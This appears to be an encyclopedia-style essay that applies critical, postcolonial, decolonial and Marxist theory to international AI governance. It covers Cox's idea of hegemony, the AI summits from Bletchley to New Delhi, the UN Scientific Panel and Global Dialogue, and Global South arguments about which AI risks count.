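# Critical, postcolonial and Global South perspectives on international AI governance

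## What critical and postcolonial theories ask about AI governance

International AI governance is the set of agreements, institutions, technical standards and habits through which governments, companies and experts try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Most writing about it concerns what the rules should be. In a smaller body of work, scholars of international relations, law, sociology and computing ask who decides what AI governance is for, who gains from that decision and who has no say in it. Critical theorists study how the present distribution of power came about, and postcolonial theorists study the lasting effects of European empire on it. Many of these writers come from Africa, Asia or Latin America, and they often combine both traditions with economic arguments about who owns the technology.

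Governments can agree that AI should be secure and trustworthy and still disagree about what that means. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). The text listed voluntary initiatives but no commitment to regulate, and critics thought it too generic to protect the public. Five months later, at the first United Nations (UN) Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that countries unable to build or govern AI will go on depending on foreign systems, some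 of which were trained on those countries' own national data. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities would not detect this dependence, which could exist even if a model passed every test and worked as its maker intended.

The word "safety" is used in both a narrow and a wide sense. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, the African researchers and practitioners Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) describe AI safety as a field that studies the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. For their own purposes they prefer a wider definition, which includes significant threats from AI systems to people and the environment and treats society as part of what can go wrong. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, uses both senses in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). He commends model evaluations and thresholds for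 dangerous capabilities, then ties safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness. The choice of definition affects public spending, because a government that adopts the narrow one pays for testing laboratories, when under the wide one it might prefer to spend the same money on regulators or data centres.

### Problem-solving theory and critical theory

The Canadian scholar Robert Cox gave international relations its standard vocabulary for this kind of dispute. Cox's *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (1981), a founding text of critical theory in the field, distinguishes two kinds of theory by what they hold fixed. Problem-solving theory "takes the world as it finds it". The theorist accepts existing institutions and power relations and looks for the source of a particular problem so that things can run smoothly again. A critical theorist examines those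 institutions and power relations themselves, asking how they arose, whom they serve and whether they are already changing, and studies the social and political whole instead of one part.

A problem-solving researcher studying the government institutes that test new AI models might ask how the institutes can share results without leaking trade secrets, or how capable a model must be before testing becomes compulsory. These questions are useful, and they can be answered because the researcher takes nearly all the surrounding arrangements as given. A critical researcher would ask why governments founded testing institutes in 2023 rather than, say, a fund for public data centres. They would also ask why nine countries and the European Commission formed the institutes' international network, and who has to rely on results they had no part in producing.

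Cox's most famous sentence is "theory is always for someone and for some purpose". He held that every theory starts from a standpoint in time and society, but that a sophisticated theorist reflects on that standpoint and gets some way beyond it. A critic therefore has to do more than point out who paid for a piece of research. The fact that the British government convened the first AI safety summit is a reason to check what the organisers left out, but it is no evidence that the dangers on the agenda were imaginary. Cox's sentence also applies to critical theorists, who write from a standpoint and for someone too.

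Scholars dispute whether Cox thought critical theory was better than problem-solving theory. *IR Theory*, an essay from the online publisher E-International Relations (E-IR), finds no such ranking in his wording. Cox credits problem-solving theory with real strength, which comes from holding so much constant, and objects mainly to its claim to be free of values. The essay is partly a reply to the scholar Chris Brown, who thinks that problem-solving theory has contributed much more since the 1980s and that critical theories have not fulfilled their potential. Cox offers a standard for judging that complaint. A critical theorist may prefer a different order, but has to choose among feasible transformations of the existing one. By that standard, a critic of AI governance who cannot say which institution should change, or how it could, has offered an incomplete critique. Cox also drew on the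 Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, which is rule that rests on the consent of the ruled as well as on coercion.

### Postcolonial, decolonial and Marxist approaches

Critics who ask where an order came from disagree about which history matters most. The Framework Convention on AI, adopted in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, helps to show how they differ. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) lists it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, with a mandate to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

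Postcolonial theory developed around the study of literature and culture. In the opening pages of *Orientalism* (1978), which the Victorian Web reproduces, Edward Said gives the title word three connected meanings. Orientalism is an academic field, a style of thought that divides the world into East and West, and, from roughly the late eighteenth century, an institution for dealing with the Orient by describing it, teaching it, settling it and ruling over it. In Said's account, knowledge of a people and authority over them grew together, and officials who believed they already knew what Orientals were like had little reason to consult them.

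Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak's *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988) considers the position of people whom others claim to speak for. It distinguishes two German verbs that English translates as "represent". *Vertreten* means to stand in for someone, as a proxy does, and *darstellen* means to portray someone, as a painter does. The French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze had said that intellectuals no longer represent the oppressed because the oppressed can speak for themselves. Spivak replied that this hides the intellectual's own position and ignores the international division of labour. The distinction also applies to diplomacy. A country may have a delegate in the room and still appear in everyone's documents only as a place that lacks capacity. An expert report may portray small farmers accurately even though no farmer had a vote on its recommendations. A postcolonial reader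 of the Council of Europe's treaty would ask who described the people it protects, and whether those people had any chance to dispute the description.

Bhambra (2014), in *Postcolonial and decolonial dialogues*, distinguishes decolonial from postcolonial theory by discipline, region and period. The main postcolonial writers came from the Middle East and South Asia and wrote mostly about the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Decolonial writers came from South America, drew on sociology and theories of underdevelopment, and started their accounts with the European arrival in the Americas in the fifteenth century.

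Their central concept is coloniality, which comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, Quijano (2007) uses "colonialism" only for formal political rule, which has ended in most places, and "coloniality" for the hierarchy of power and knowledge that outlasted it. Colonisers sorted the conquered into "races" and assigned work accordingly, with wages for some and serfdom or slavery for others, and later generations mistook the categories for facts of nature. The hierarchy of knowledge developed more slowly. Colonisers first repressed local ways of knowing, then taught their own, partially and to a selected few, as a way into power. European culture became something to aspire to and eventually passed for the universal model. Quijano finds that this hierarchy rests on a view of knowledge in which Europeans are the subjects who know and everybody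 else is an object to know about.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) brought these ideas into AI research early with *Decolonial AI*. Its proposals include a "reverse tutelage" in which those who usually teach would learn instead. *Insidious by Design* (2026) applies the same ideas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It draws on the African scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni's observation that African researchers supply raw experience while the concepts for interpreting it come from abroad. It argues that if language models reproduce that division of labour, teaching students to question them is a matter of intellectual independence as well as good pedagogy. A decolonial reader would ask whether the treaty's ideas of rights and risk come from one part of the world, and which other ideas had to disappear for these to look universal.

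China is hard to fit into Quijano's account, in which the main beneficiaries are Europeans and their North American descendants, with Japan as the chief addition. Yet in July 2026 two civil society coalitions told the UN that AI had consolidated "neocolonial structures of development" and blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations", according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Quijano did leave some room for such a case. He describes the imperialism that followed colonial rule as an association of interests between dominant groups in unequal countries, and he grants that coloniality does not cover every form of exploitation. This makes the theory fit the facts better, but if any dominant group anywhere can take part, "colonial" explains less than it seemed to.

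Marxist political economists would say that capitalism is enough to explain today's data economy. In their account, firms own the means of production and expand by taking whatever they can turn to profit. The geographer David Harvey calls one form of this "accumulation by dispossession". Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, answer that traditional Marxists misread the history, because slavery and the plantation were central to the growth of industrial capitalism rather than an early stage that it left behind. They conclude that an explanation of today's data economy must include colonialism as well. From this they develop their thesis of data colonialism, which treats the taking of data from human life for profit as a new stage of colonial appropriation.

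Marxist and decolonial writers would accept many of the same facts but disagree about the causes. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) reports that contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines review hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, often with little or no counselling. A Marxist expects employers to treat workers this way wherever labour is cheap and weakly organised, including in poor districts of rich countries. A decolonial writer expects race and colonial history to affect who ends up doing the work. The paper traces many of AI's harms to structural inequality that also affects marginalised communities in Europe and North America, which fits the Marxist explanation slightly better but does little to settle the disagreement. A Marxist reader of the treaty would ask who will own the chips, data and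 models once it is in force, and whether any clause changes that. Legal scholars who work under the name Third World Approaches to International Law ask a similar question about international law as a whole.

These labels are more useful for classifying arguments than for classifying people. In *Epistemic daring*, an interviewer asks Spivak to place herself in the debate between the postcolonial and the decolonial, and she answers, "I cannot situate myself in this discussion."

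### Names for technologies and for groups of countries

The systems that count as "frontier AI" change over time, and one at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. Frontier-risk governance covers the summits, reports, institutes and commitments that address severe harms from such systems. "Compute" means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI. These are unevenly distributed, and much of the argument between richer and poorer countries is about who has them.

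The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which writers group together for their shared history and position in the world economy. The Global North is its counterpart. Neither term is strictly geographical, since Australia belongs to the North. Writers disagree about whether so many countries form a useful group.

Some authors prefer the term "Global Majority", but they use it differently. Anthony and colleagues use South and North for states and institutions, and Global Majority and Global Minority for people. They follow Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, who applies "Global Majority" to Black, Asian, Brown and dual-heritage people, peoples indigenous to the global south, and people racialised as minorities. In this usage, a Black family in London belongs to the Global Majority even though Britain is in the Global North. Okolo and Raji (2026),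 in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply the term to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania with a history of socioeconomic marginalisation and racialised communities. They seem to include China, while treating its AI capacity as an exception.

An author's choice of term shows what they want to emphasize. "South" refers to a position in the world economy, while "Majority" refers to numbers and race and makes the richer countries look like the exception. "Developing countries", the usual phrase at the UN, indicates least about how anyone became poor. Statistics about the Global Majority may count either people or states, so readers should check which.

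### The main forums

Governments discuss AI in many forums. Sengupta cites a Global Partners Digital count of more than 50 international initiatives by October 2023, nearly a quarter of them inside the UN system. Institutions also change their names quickly. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its title that December and is now the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

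The newest bodies are the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue, both set up by a General Assembly resolution in August 2025 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The panel's 40 experts wrote a preliminary first report in three months (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026), in which they warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). They presented it at the Dialogue's first meeting, which drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

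Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists four themes in the meeting's programme: "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, and human rights. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also covers safety alongside inclusiveness, with a chapter on each, and proposes a global system centred on the UN.

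| Forum | Date | Membership | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | 2019 | OECD countries, with the endorsement of the G20 | Five principles to guide national policy |
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020; merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 | 15 founding members | Connect AI research with policy |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | 193 member states | Ethical guidance for governments |
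| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union | Guiding principles, and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| AI summits | Bletchley Park, November 2023; Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments, companies and experts at the host's invitation | Joint declarations and voluntary commitments |
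| AI safety institutes | From November 2023; international network from May 2024 | National bodies; nine countries and the European Commission launched the network | Test frontier AI and develop methods of measurement |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Final report, September 2024 | Appointed experts | Proposals for global AI governance |
| UN Scientific Panel | Resolution, August 2025; experts named February 2026 | 40 experts from all regions | Regular reports on the evidence |
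| UN Global Dialogue | Resolution, August 2025; first meeting in Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Annual discussion of AI governance |

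## Is frontier-risk governance a hegemonic project?

In November 2023, when ministers met at Bletchley Park for the first AI summit, a handful of companies, nearly all of them American, built the most capable AI systems. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, agreeing that these systems posed particular risks, some of them possibly catastrophic. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed, although none of them had a frontier AI company. A follower of Cox would ask why they accepted this account of the problem. Some may simply have believed it. Another possible answer is hegemony, which Cox defined more narrowly than most people do.

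### Cox's theory of hegemony

For Cox, hegemony is a fit between material power, ideology and institutions. Most writing on international relations uses the word to mean that one state is much stronger than the others, which Cox preferred to call domination. He based his concept on Gramsci's account of class rule inside a country. In that account, a class leads, rather than just rules, when it makes real concessions to weaker groups and presents its own interests as everybody's. Similarly, a leading state founds an order that most other states find compatible with their interests, while keeping force in reserve.

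Cox's example of hegemony is Britain between about 1845 and 1875. Free trade and the gold standard suited Britain as the leading industrial economy, but anyone could adopt these doctrines, and the British navy enforced market rules on peripheral countries that broke them. He counted the years from 1875 to 1945 as non-hegemonic, dated American hegemony from 1945 to about 1965, and thought it was breaking up after that. US strength in AI therefore does not prove hegemony in his sense.

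Gramsci used the term "historic bloc" for the combination of economic relations, political institutions and ideas that support one another and hold such leadership together. A bloc needs intellectuals, the people who work out its ideas and techniques and give its members a common identity. In AI these would include the researchers, funders and think-tank staff who supply concepts such as "frontier model". The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American foreign policy think tank, reports that it helped sketch out the possibility of an AI institute and argued for an international commitment to test sophisticated models before release. A Gramscian would probably place its staff inside the bloc, but in Gramsci's theory they can belong to it without taking orders from a company or being wrong.

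Cox studied world orders by dividing them into material capabilities, ideas and institutions. Sinclair (2016) explains these categories in *Robert W. Cox's Method of Historical Structures Redux*. Material capabilities are technologies, industrial plant and natural resources. Ideas are either assumptions that everyone shares, such as diplomatic immunity, or different groups' competing views of a good order. Institutions stabilise an order, but they can also develop independently of it or become sites of conflict. None of the three determines the others, and only historical research can establish how they connect in a given case.

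In AI, the material capabilities are chips, data centres, models and the money to pay for them. The ideas include the assumption that someone should test very capable models before release, and the institutions are the summits and AI safety institutes. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* presents a competing picture of order. It objects to access standards and rules made by "small cliques", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, and would put the UN at the centre.

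Sinclair, who co-edited Cox's collected essays, thinks the method shows the parts of a structure clearly but leaves unclear how and why the structure changes. Pass (2018), in *Gramsci meets emergentist materialism*, more harshly accuses Cox's followers of reading Gramsci one-sidedly and giving a partial, sometimes mistaken, account of the present world system. These criticisms matter for AI because an analyst can easily list American chips, the idea of frontier risk and a summit together and assume that the chips produced the idea and the summit. Showing this would take evidence of who proposed what, and of what the other governments would have done otherwise.

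In a 1983 essay on Gramsci, Cox argued that international organisations help to sustain hegemony in five ways. They embody rules that let the dominant economic forces expand, are themselves products of the hegemonic order, legitimise its norms, draw in elites from peripheral countries, and absorb ideas that opponents might have used against it. Cox was thinking of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which has staff, money and weighted votes. A summit lasts a few days and has none of these, so it would be surprising if it fitted his account perfectly.

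### The argument that leading powers define the risk

Few peer-reviewed articles in international relations apply Cox or Gramsci to AI, and even fewer apply them to the summits. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that research on the subject was mostly descriptive and had done little to explain why governance took the form it did. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes Cox in its bibliography. The fullest application, Xiong's *Beyond the Multitude* (2025), uses Cox's later work to explain the "digital hegemony" of American technology companies and has little to do with summits. Zuckerman's *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025) applies Gramsci to culture and argues that large language models encode the values of the historic bloc that built them, which makes those values hard to change.

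The case against frontier-risk governance has to be put together from Cox's criteria and the scattered remarks of critics. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leading states and firms define which risks from AI count as an international problem.
2. That definition suits their position.
3. Other governments consent to it.
4. An order in which the strong define the common interest and the weak agree is hegemonic, so frontier-risk governance is hegemonic.

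There is decent evidence that leading states set the terms of AI governance. Okolo and Raji find that the United Kingdom and the United States tend to dominate discussion of it, and they describe a "glaring absence" of leadership from the Global Majority. Every AI summit host until 2026 was a rich country, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions modelled on nuclear ones, observes that hosts can shape a summit's programme and that governments use summits to announce their own initiatives.

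Defining danger by what a model can do suits the leaders because the people best placed to examine that danger are those with access to the model, the staff to test it and enough compute. The usual remedy, testing before release, also leaves ownership unchanged. If the governments at Bletchley had treated the concentration of AI in a few firms as the main danger, those firms would have had much more to lose. This shows that the definition is convenient for them, but not that they chose it for that reason or that it is false.

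Consent is the hardest premise to establish, because a signature alone does not show why a government signed. Kenya might have signed out of conviction, to maintain good relations with London, or because it could join the discussions without giving anything up. China also signed, but it has its own frontier companies and is the main rival of the United States, so American leadership can hardly explain its agreement. More likely, Chinese officials saw some of the same dangers or wanted a say in whatever came next.

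### The summits against Cox's five features

The most detailed rules from the early summits were promises by companies. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 firms promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves. Nine of the firms were American, and only three came from the Global South, two from the United Arab Emirates and one from China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that some companies had already defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and expects that later summits could harmonise such agreements into standards comparable to nuclear safeguards.

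A follower of Robert Cox would see a few firms' internal rules starting to become rules for everyone. However, Cox had in mind rules that help the dominant economic forces expand, and a promise to hold back a dangerous model would slow a company down if the company kept it. The better evidence that frontier-risk governance is a hegemonic project is that the companies' promises left the ownership of chips, data and models unchanged.

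The early AI summits fit well with Cox's account of how a dominant order produces international institutions. Cox held that the leading state usually starts such institutions and must at least support them, and that it consults second-rank countries before the rest. Britain convened the first summit with American backing. In the same week Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, said that America could "catalyze global action and build global consensus" as no other country could, according to Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026). At Seoul the leaders of only ten countries and the European Union signed the main declaration, none of them from Africa or Latin America, while a larger group signed a separate ministerial statement. The 2025 Paris summit fits Cox's account much less well, because the United States refused to sign its declaration.

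The summits had a strong start as a source of legitimacy. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* rightly describes the Bletchley Declaration as unusual for having the support of both Washington and Beijing, though it also calls the declaration the first international statement of shared principles for AI governance, overlooking the OECD's principles of 2019. The article adds that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a livestreamed conversation with Elon Musk during the event, and that academics expected universities to remain central to the series, which did not happen. In Gramsci's terms, the loss of that central role is a weakness in the project, because an order that relies on consent has reason to keep independent scholars on its side.

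The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought that summits, declarations and voluntary commitments together often looked more like "governance spectacle" than a path to substantive action. If informed observers see these efforts as spectacle, the efforts do little to legitimate anything.

Cox described the co-opting of elites with Gramsci's term *trasformismo*, which referred to the Italian practice of bringing potential opposition leaders into the governing coalition. He thought that people from peripheral countries who joined international institutions to change them from within would end up bringing home only those elements of "modernisation" that suited established local powers. He compared hegemony to a pillow that absorbs an attacker's blows until the attacker finds it comfortable to rest on.

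Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and India's technology minister wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Either could be an instance of trasformismo or of a government gaining influence. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the newcomers changed a decision, which a membership list doesn't show.

Many critics have not been drawn into the official process at all. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports that as the official summits narrowed their focus, people whom the organisers had sidelined built up their own parallel events, including the Global South AI Research Colloquium and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium. This is outright exclusion, which Cox's theory would predict where hegemony is thin.

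### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

The AI summits' change of theme may be an example of opposing ideas being absorbed. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, trust, safety and security made up one of five workstreams, alongside public goods, the labour market, culture and global governance. In New Delhi, safe and trusted AI was one of seven working groups, and others dealt with inclusion and with "democratising" AI resources. Developing countries had been asking for these subjects to be addressed. Okolo and Raji, writing before the New Delhi summit, saw India's turn as host as a positive sign.

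Cox's example of how such a gain can go wrong is "self-reliance", which began as a demand by poor countries to develop on their own terms, outside the control of the world economy. International agencies then adopted the word for programmes that helped the rural poor to look after themselves, which was cheaper and threatened nobody. "Democratising AI" could go the same way if it starts as a claim to share decisions about the technology and comes to mean only cheaper access to somebody else's model.

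The Bletchley declaration was mainly about frontier risk, but it also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. Two years later, after considerable effort by the countries that wanted the change, the New Delhi declaration was mainly about development and said less about frontier risk. Yet it did not commit any government to regulate or any company to give up control of anything. The South seems to have gained a large share of the agenda but very little else.

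Calling this absorption would go too far, at least for now. The word implies that the new theme defused a challenge, but India's government was not mounting one. It wanted investment, recognition and a domestic AI industry, and a summit about impact served those aims well. Cox would answer that elites in peripheral countries usually gain something from such arrangements. He may be right, but no summit could disprove a theory that counts every southern failure as exclusion and every southern success as absorption.

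### Scientists, reluctant firms and an absent hegemon

Much of the pressure to take frontier risk seriously came from outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's neural networks possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The warning about safeguards came from the UN's Scientific Panel. A Gramscian can reply that intellectuals can serve a bloc without being employed by it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether their warnings are correct. If they are, other governments have a good reason to agree that doesn't depend on hegemony.

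Companies' attitude to regulation also complicates the thesis. In May 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued on television for rules based on how people apply AI, for example in education or healthcare. The economist Cecilia Rikap, who wrote the report for Common Wealth, a British think tank, considers this typical of the big firms, which she says wanted government to regulate the uses of AI but not its production. She sees their influence in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which did not require companies to disclose their training data or model parameters.

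But frontier-risk governance is aimed at production, since its purpose is to examine a model before anyone applies it. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, which fits Rikap's description poorly. If Nadella spoke for the industry, the industry would not have chosen the definition of risk adopted at Bletchley.

Critics can partly answer this by pointing out that firms have different interests. A laboratory that already tests its models can accept a testing requirement more easily than a smaller rival can. A voluntary commitment may also prevent legislation. Both points are plausible, but they show only that leading firms could tolerate the regime, not that they led it.

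The conduct of the United States is a bigger problem for the hegemonic reading. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, both declined to sign the declaration. The United States later opposed the UN's Scientific Panel. In Cox's account, a hegemonic institution needs at least the support of the leading state, but frontier-risk governance has continued in some form without much American support.

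The strongest reply is to concede that safety was never the hegemonic idea and to argue that rapid adoption is. The American AI Action Plan of 2025, which Rikap quotes, calls on the country to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticises the Paris meeting because it "pivoted to boosterism" instead of addressing the dangers of artificial general intelligence. A year after the Paris meeting, the United States signed the declaration in New Delhi.

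Adoption also looks more like one of Cox's hegemonic doctrines than safety does. Like free trade in 1850, it promises something to everyone, delivers part of what it promises, and benefits the leading producer most. The reply is convincing, but it shifts the question from frontier-risk governance to adoption. If adoption is the hegemonic project, frontier-risk governance is at most something its supporters tolerated for two years and then left behind.

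Even for adoption, it is unclear how much of the agreement is consent. Rikap records that in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, and that in June 2026 he threatened the European Union with 100 per cent tariffs if it agreed on a common digital tax. Every hegemonic order keeps some force in the background, as Victorian Britain did. But when a leading state has to make threats this large in public, and to its allies, it is probably exercising domination in Cox's sense.

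### Two other Marxist readings

Rikap's Common Wealth report explains American power without relying on consent. It argues that a coalition of the US government and the largest American technology firms governs by making others dependent on its technology. The coalition's members are "frenemies" who strengthen each other against the rest of the world but compete for dominance at home. The government promotes the firms abroad and pays for research, and the firms supply cloud computing, AI and surveillance data.

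In the US government's fiscal year 2025, Microsoft's active contracts with the Department of Defense were worth just over $1.5 billion, while the company's total revenue in its own fiscal year 2025 was $281.7 billion. Rikap concludes from this that the government needs the cloud companies more than they need its money, and that they want political protection in return. The government has tried to regain some leverage by taking a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel and by charging Nvidia a 25 per cent fee on certain chip sales to China.

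Rikap borrows the concept of "weaponised interdependence" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state can exploit a network its companies control by cutting others off at a chokepoint or by monitoring what passes through. Rikap's examples of cutoffs include Microsoft's suspension of the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and a temporary American ban on foreign use of certain models from the AI company Anthropic. A government that runs its ministries on American clouds is exposed to this regardless of what it signed at the Bletchley or New Delhi summits, which may be why the summits hardly matter to Rikap's argument.

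Rikap analyses power well but covers persuasion less, although she does argue that the firms spread a belief that their technology is essential to progress and the only defence against China. She also differs from Xiong on what to do. Xiong holds that civil society needs a state's help to resist American technology firms, and offers China, which has placed political limits on its own firms since 2016, as the most compelling example. Rikap sees the Chinese government's relationship with its technology giants as not very different from the American one. The remedy in the Common Wealth report is a tax on the big firms, coordinated among like-minded governments, and a publicly led alternative to their cloud services.

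A third explanation starts from profits. Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, argues that the AI investment boom is a response to a crisis of capitalism, not the start of a new era of growth. He relies on the historical sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who found the same sequence in Dutch, British and American dominance. In each case, the leading power's capital first expanded production and trade, then moved into finance when profitable openings in its core industries ran short. Arrighi called this financial stage the autumn of a hegemony.

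Timcke sees signs of autumn in AI. Private investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than four-fifths of the world total, while the leading developers were losing money and their valuations depended on future profits. He concedes that the evidence is mixed, since data centres are tangible, productive assets.

Some of Timcke's figures are out of date. In one passage he compares Anthropic's valuation of $61 billion with annual revenue of $5 billion, but in another he reports that its annual recurring revenue had reached $47 billion by mid-2026. Demand has therefore grown much faster than the older figures suggest. Timcke argues that the cost of training and running the models has consistently offset such gains.

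His suggestion that AI progress was approaching a ceiling is even weaker. It rests partly on the cool reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and he acknowledges that improvements followed.

China aims to build AI into 90 per cent of key economic areas by 2030, and Timcke takes seriously the view that wide adoption may matter as much as having the best model. He still thinks China is unlikely to succeed the United States as hegemon in the medium term, because a hegemon must organise demand for the whole world and China's low wages hold down demand at home. He expects a long interregnum in which nobody leads.

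One would expect summits in such a period to have shifting themes, vague texts and unreliable sponsors, and that is a fair description of the summits since Paris. Timcke also remarks that AI companies seeking revenue could exploit poorer states' fear of falling behind. This explanation of the enthusiasm for "impact" is less flattering than saying that the South succeeded or that its demands were absorbed.

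### What would count against the thesis

Some predictions of the claim that frontier-risk governance is hegemonic have already failed. The claim implies that the leading state will go on supporting the regime, but the United States did so for little more than a year. It also implies that the regime's rules will never burden the leading firms much. A binding limit on training or releasing models would be strong evidence against the claim if those firms had opposed it and then had to obey it. So would interviews or government papers showing that Brazilian or Kenyan officials had reached the same view of the risks, based on their own scientists' advice, before the UK government invited them to take part.

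The newer claim, that adoption is the hegemonic idea, needs different tests. It would be weaker if most developing countries adopted AI by running Chinese or home-grown models on their own machines, because they would be agreeing to the technology without accepting American leadership. It would also be weaker if a group of southern governments won something that shifted control, such as shared public data centres or a right to inspect the systems they buy, and kept it despite American objections.

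The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, offers an early chance to check this. Brookings is not hopeful about the setting. Geneva already hosts AI for Good, the annual summit of the UN's telecommunications agency. Almost half of that summit's speakers one year came from technology companies, and its organisers censored the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane's remarks on AI's effects on society.

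## Whose risks count as AI safety?

At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers framed the safety session around interoperability, or making different countries' rules compatible. This left open what the rules should protect people from, a question several delegates raised. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reports that Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks.

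Political scientists call the process that decides which problems get official attention agenda-setting. In AI safety, much of it happens through measurement. A regulator can set a limit on a danger only if someone can measure it, and a ministry can defend a budget more easily with a number. Harms that nobody has a test for tend to remain anecdotal. The people who design the tests therefore settle much of what a standard will cover before governments vote on it.

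Stories about the future can have a similar effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: one from a research institute that expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, and one from a group that studies AI's present harms. It concludes that such narratives make AI's course look fixed, and so make fewer policies seem reasonable. People who fear extinction push for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms see reform as futile. Three texts are a small sample, though, and reading them can't show whether any minister acted on them.

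### Model risk and deployment risk

Liz Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes model risk, which comes from what a system can do, from deployment risk, which comes from where and how people use it. Model risks include deception, autonomous behaviour and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Her examples of deployment risk include a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no way to appeal, and credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers.

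If a bank in Nairobi bought a credit-scoring system that relied on payslips and card payments, a market trader who deals in cash and has neither would get a low score and be unable to borrow. The system would be working as its maker intended, and testers looking for deception or hacking skills would find nothing wrong with it. Orembo considers the worries about frontier models legitimate, but objects that international safety work increasingly measures model risk and overlooks other risks.

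She also argues that many safety rules depend on institutions they never mention. A transparency report does little unless a journalist reads it, a regulator with the power to fine acts on it, or a court hears the person who was harmed. The rules also assume reliable electricity and connectivity, and formal jobs that generate records. If a country copies the same rule but its data protection authority has no staff, companies may publish their reports on time without any effect.

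This is convincing, but it applies to medicines and building codes as much as to AI. It also implies, though Orembo doesn't say so, that a country whose courts and regulators are unlikely to catch a harm after release has more reason to want the developer to find it before release. Weak institutions therefore strengthen the case for testing both models and what happens when people use them.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) agrees with Orembo about what to test. It concludes that "the unit of evaluation must be the deployed system", which includes the tools, environment and users around a model.

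### How "antibiotic" became "insecticide"

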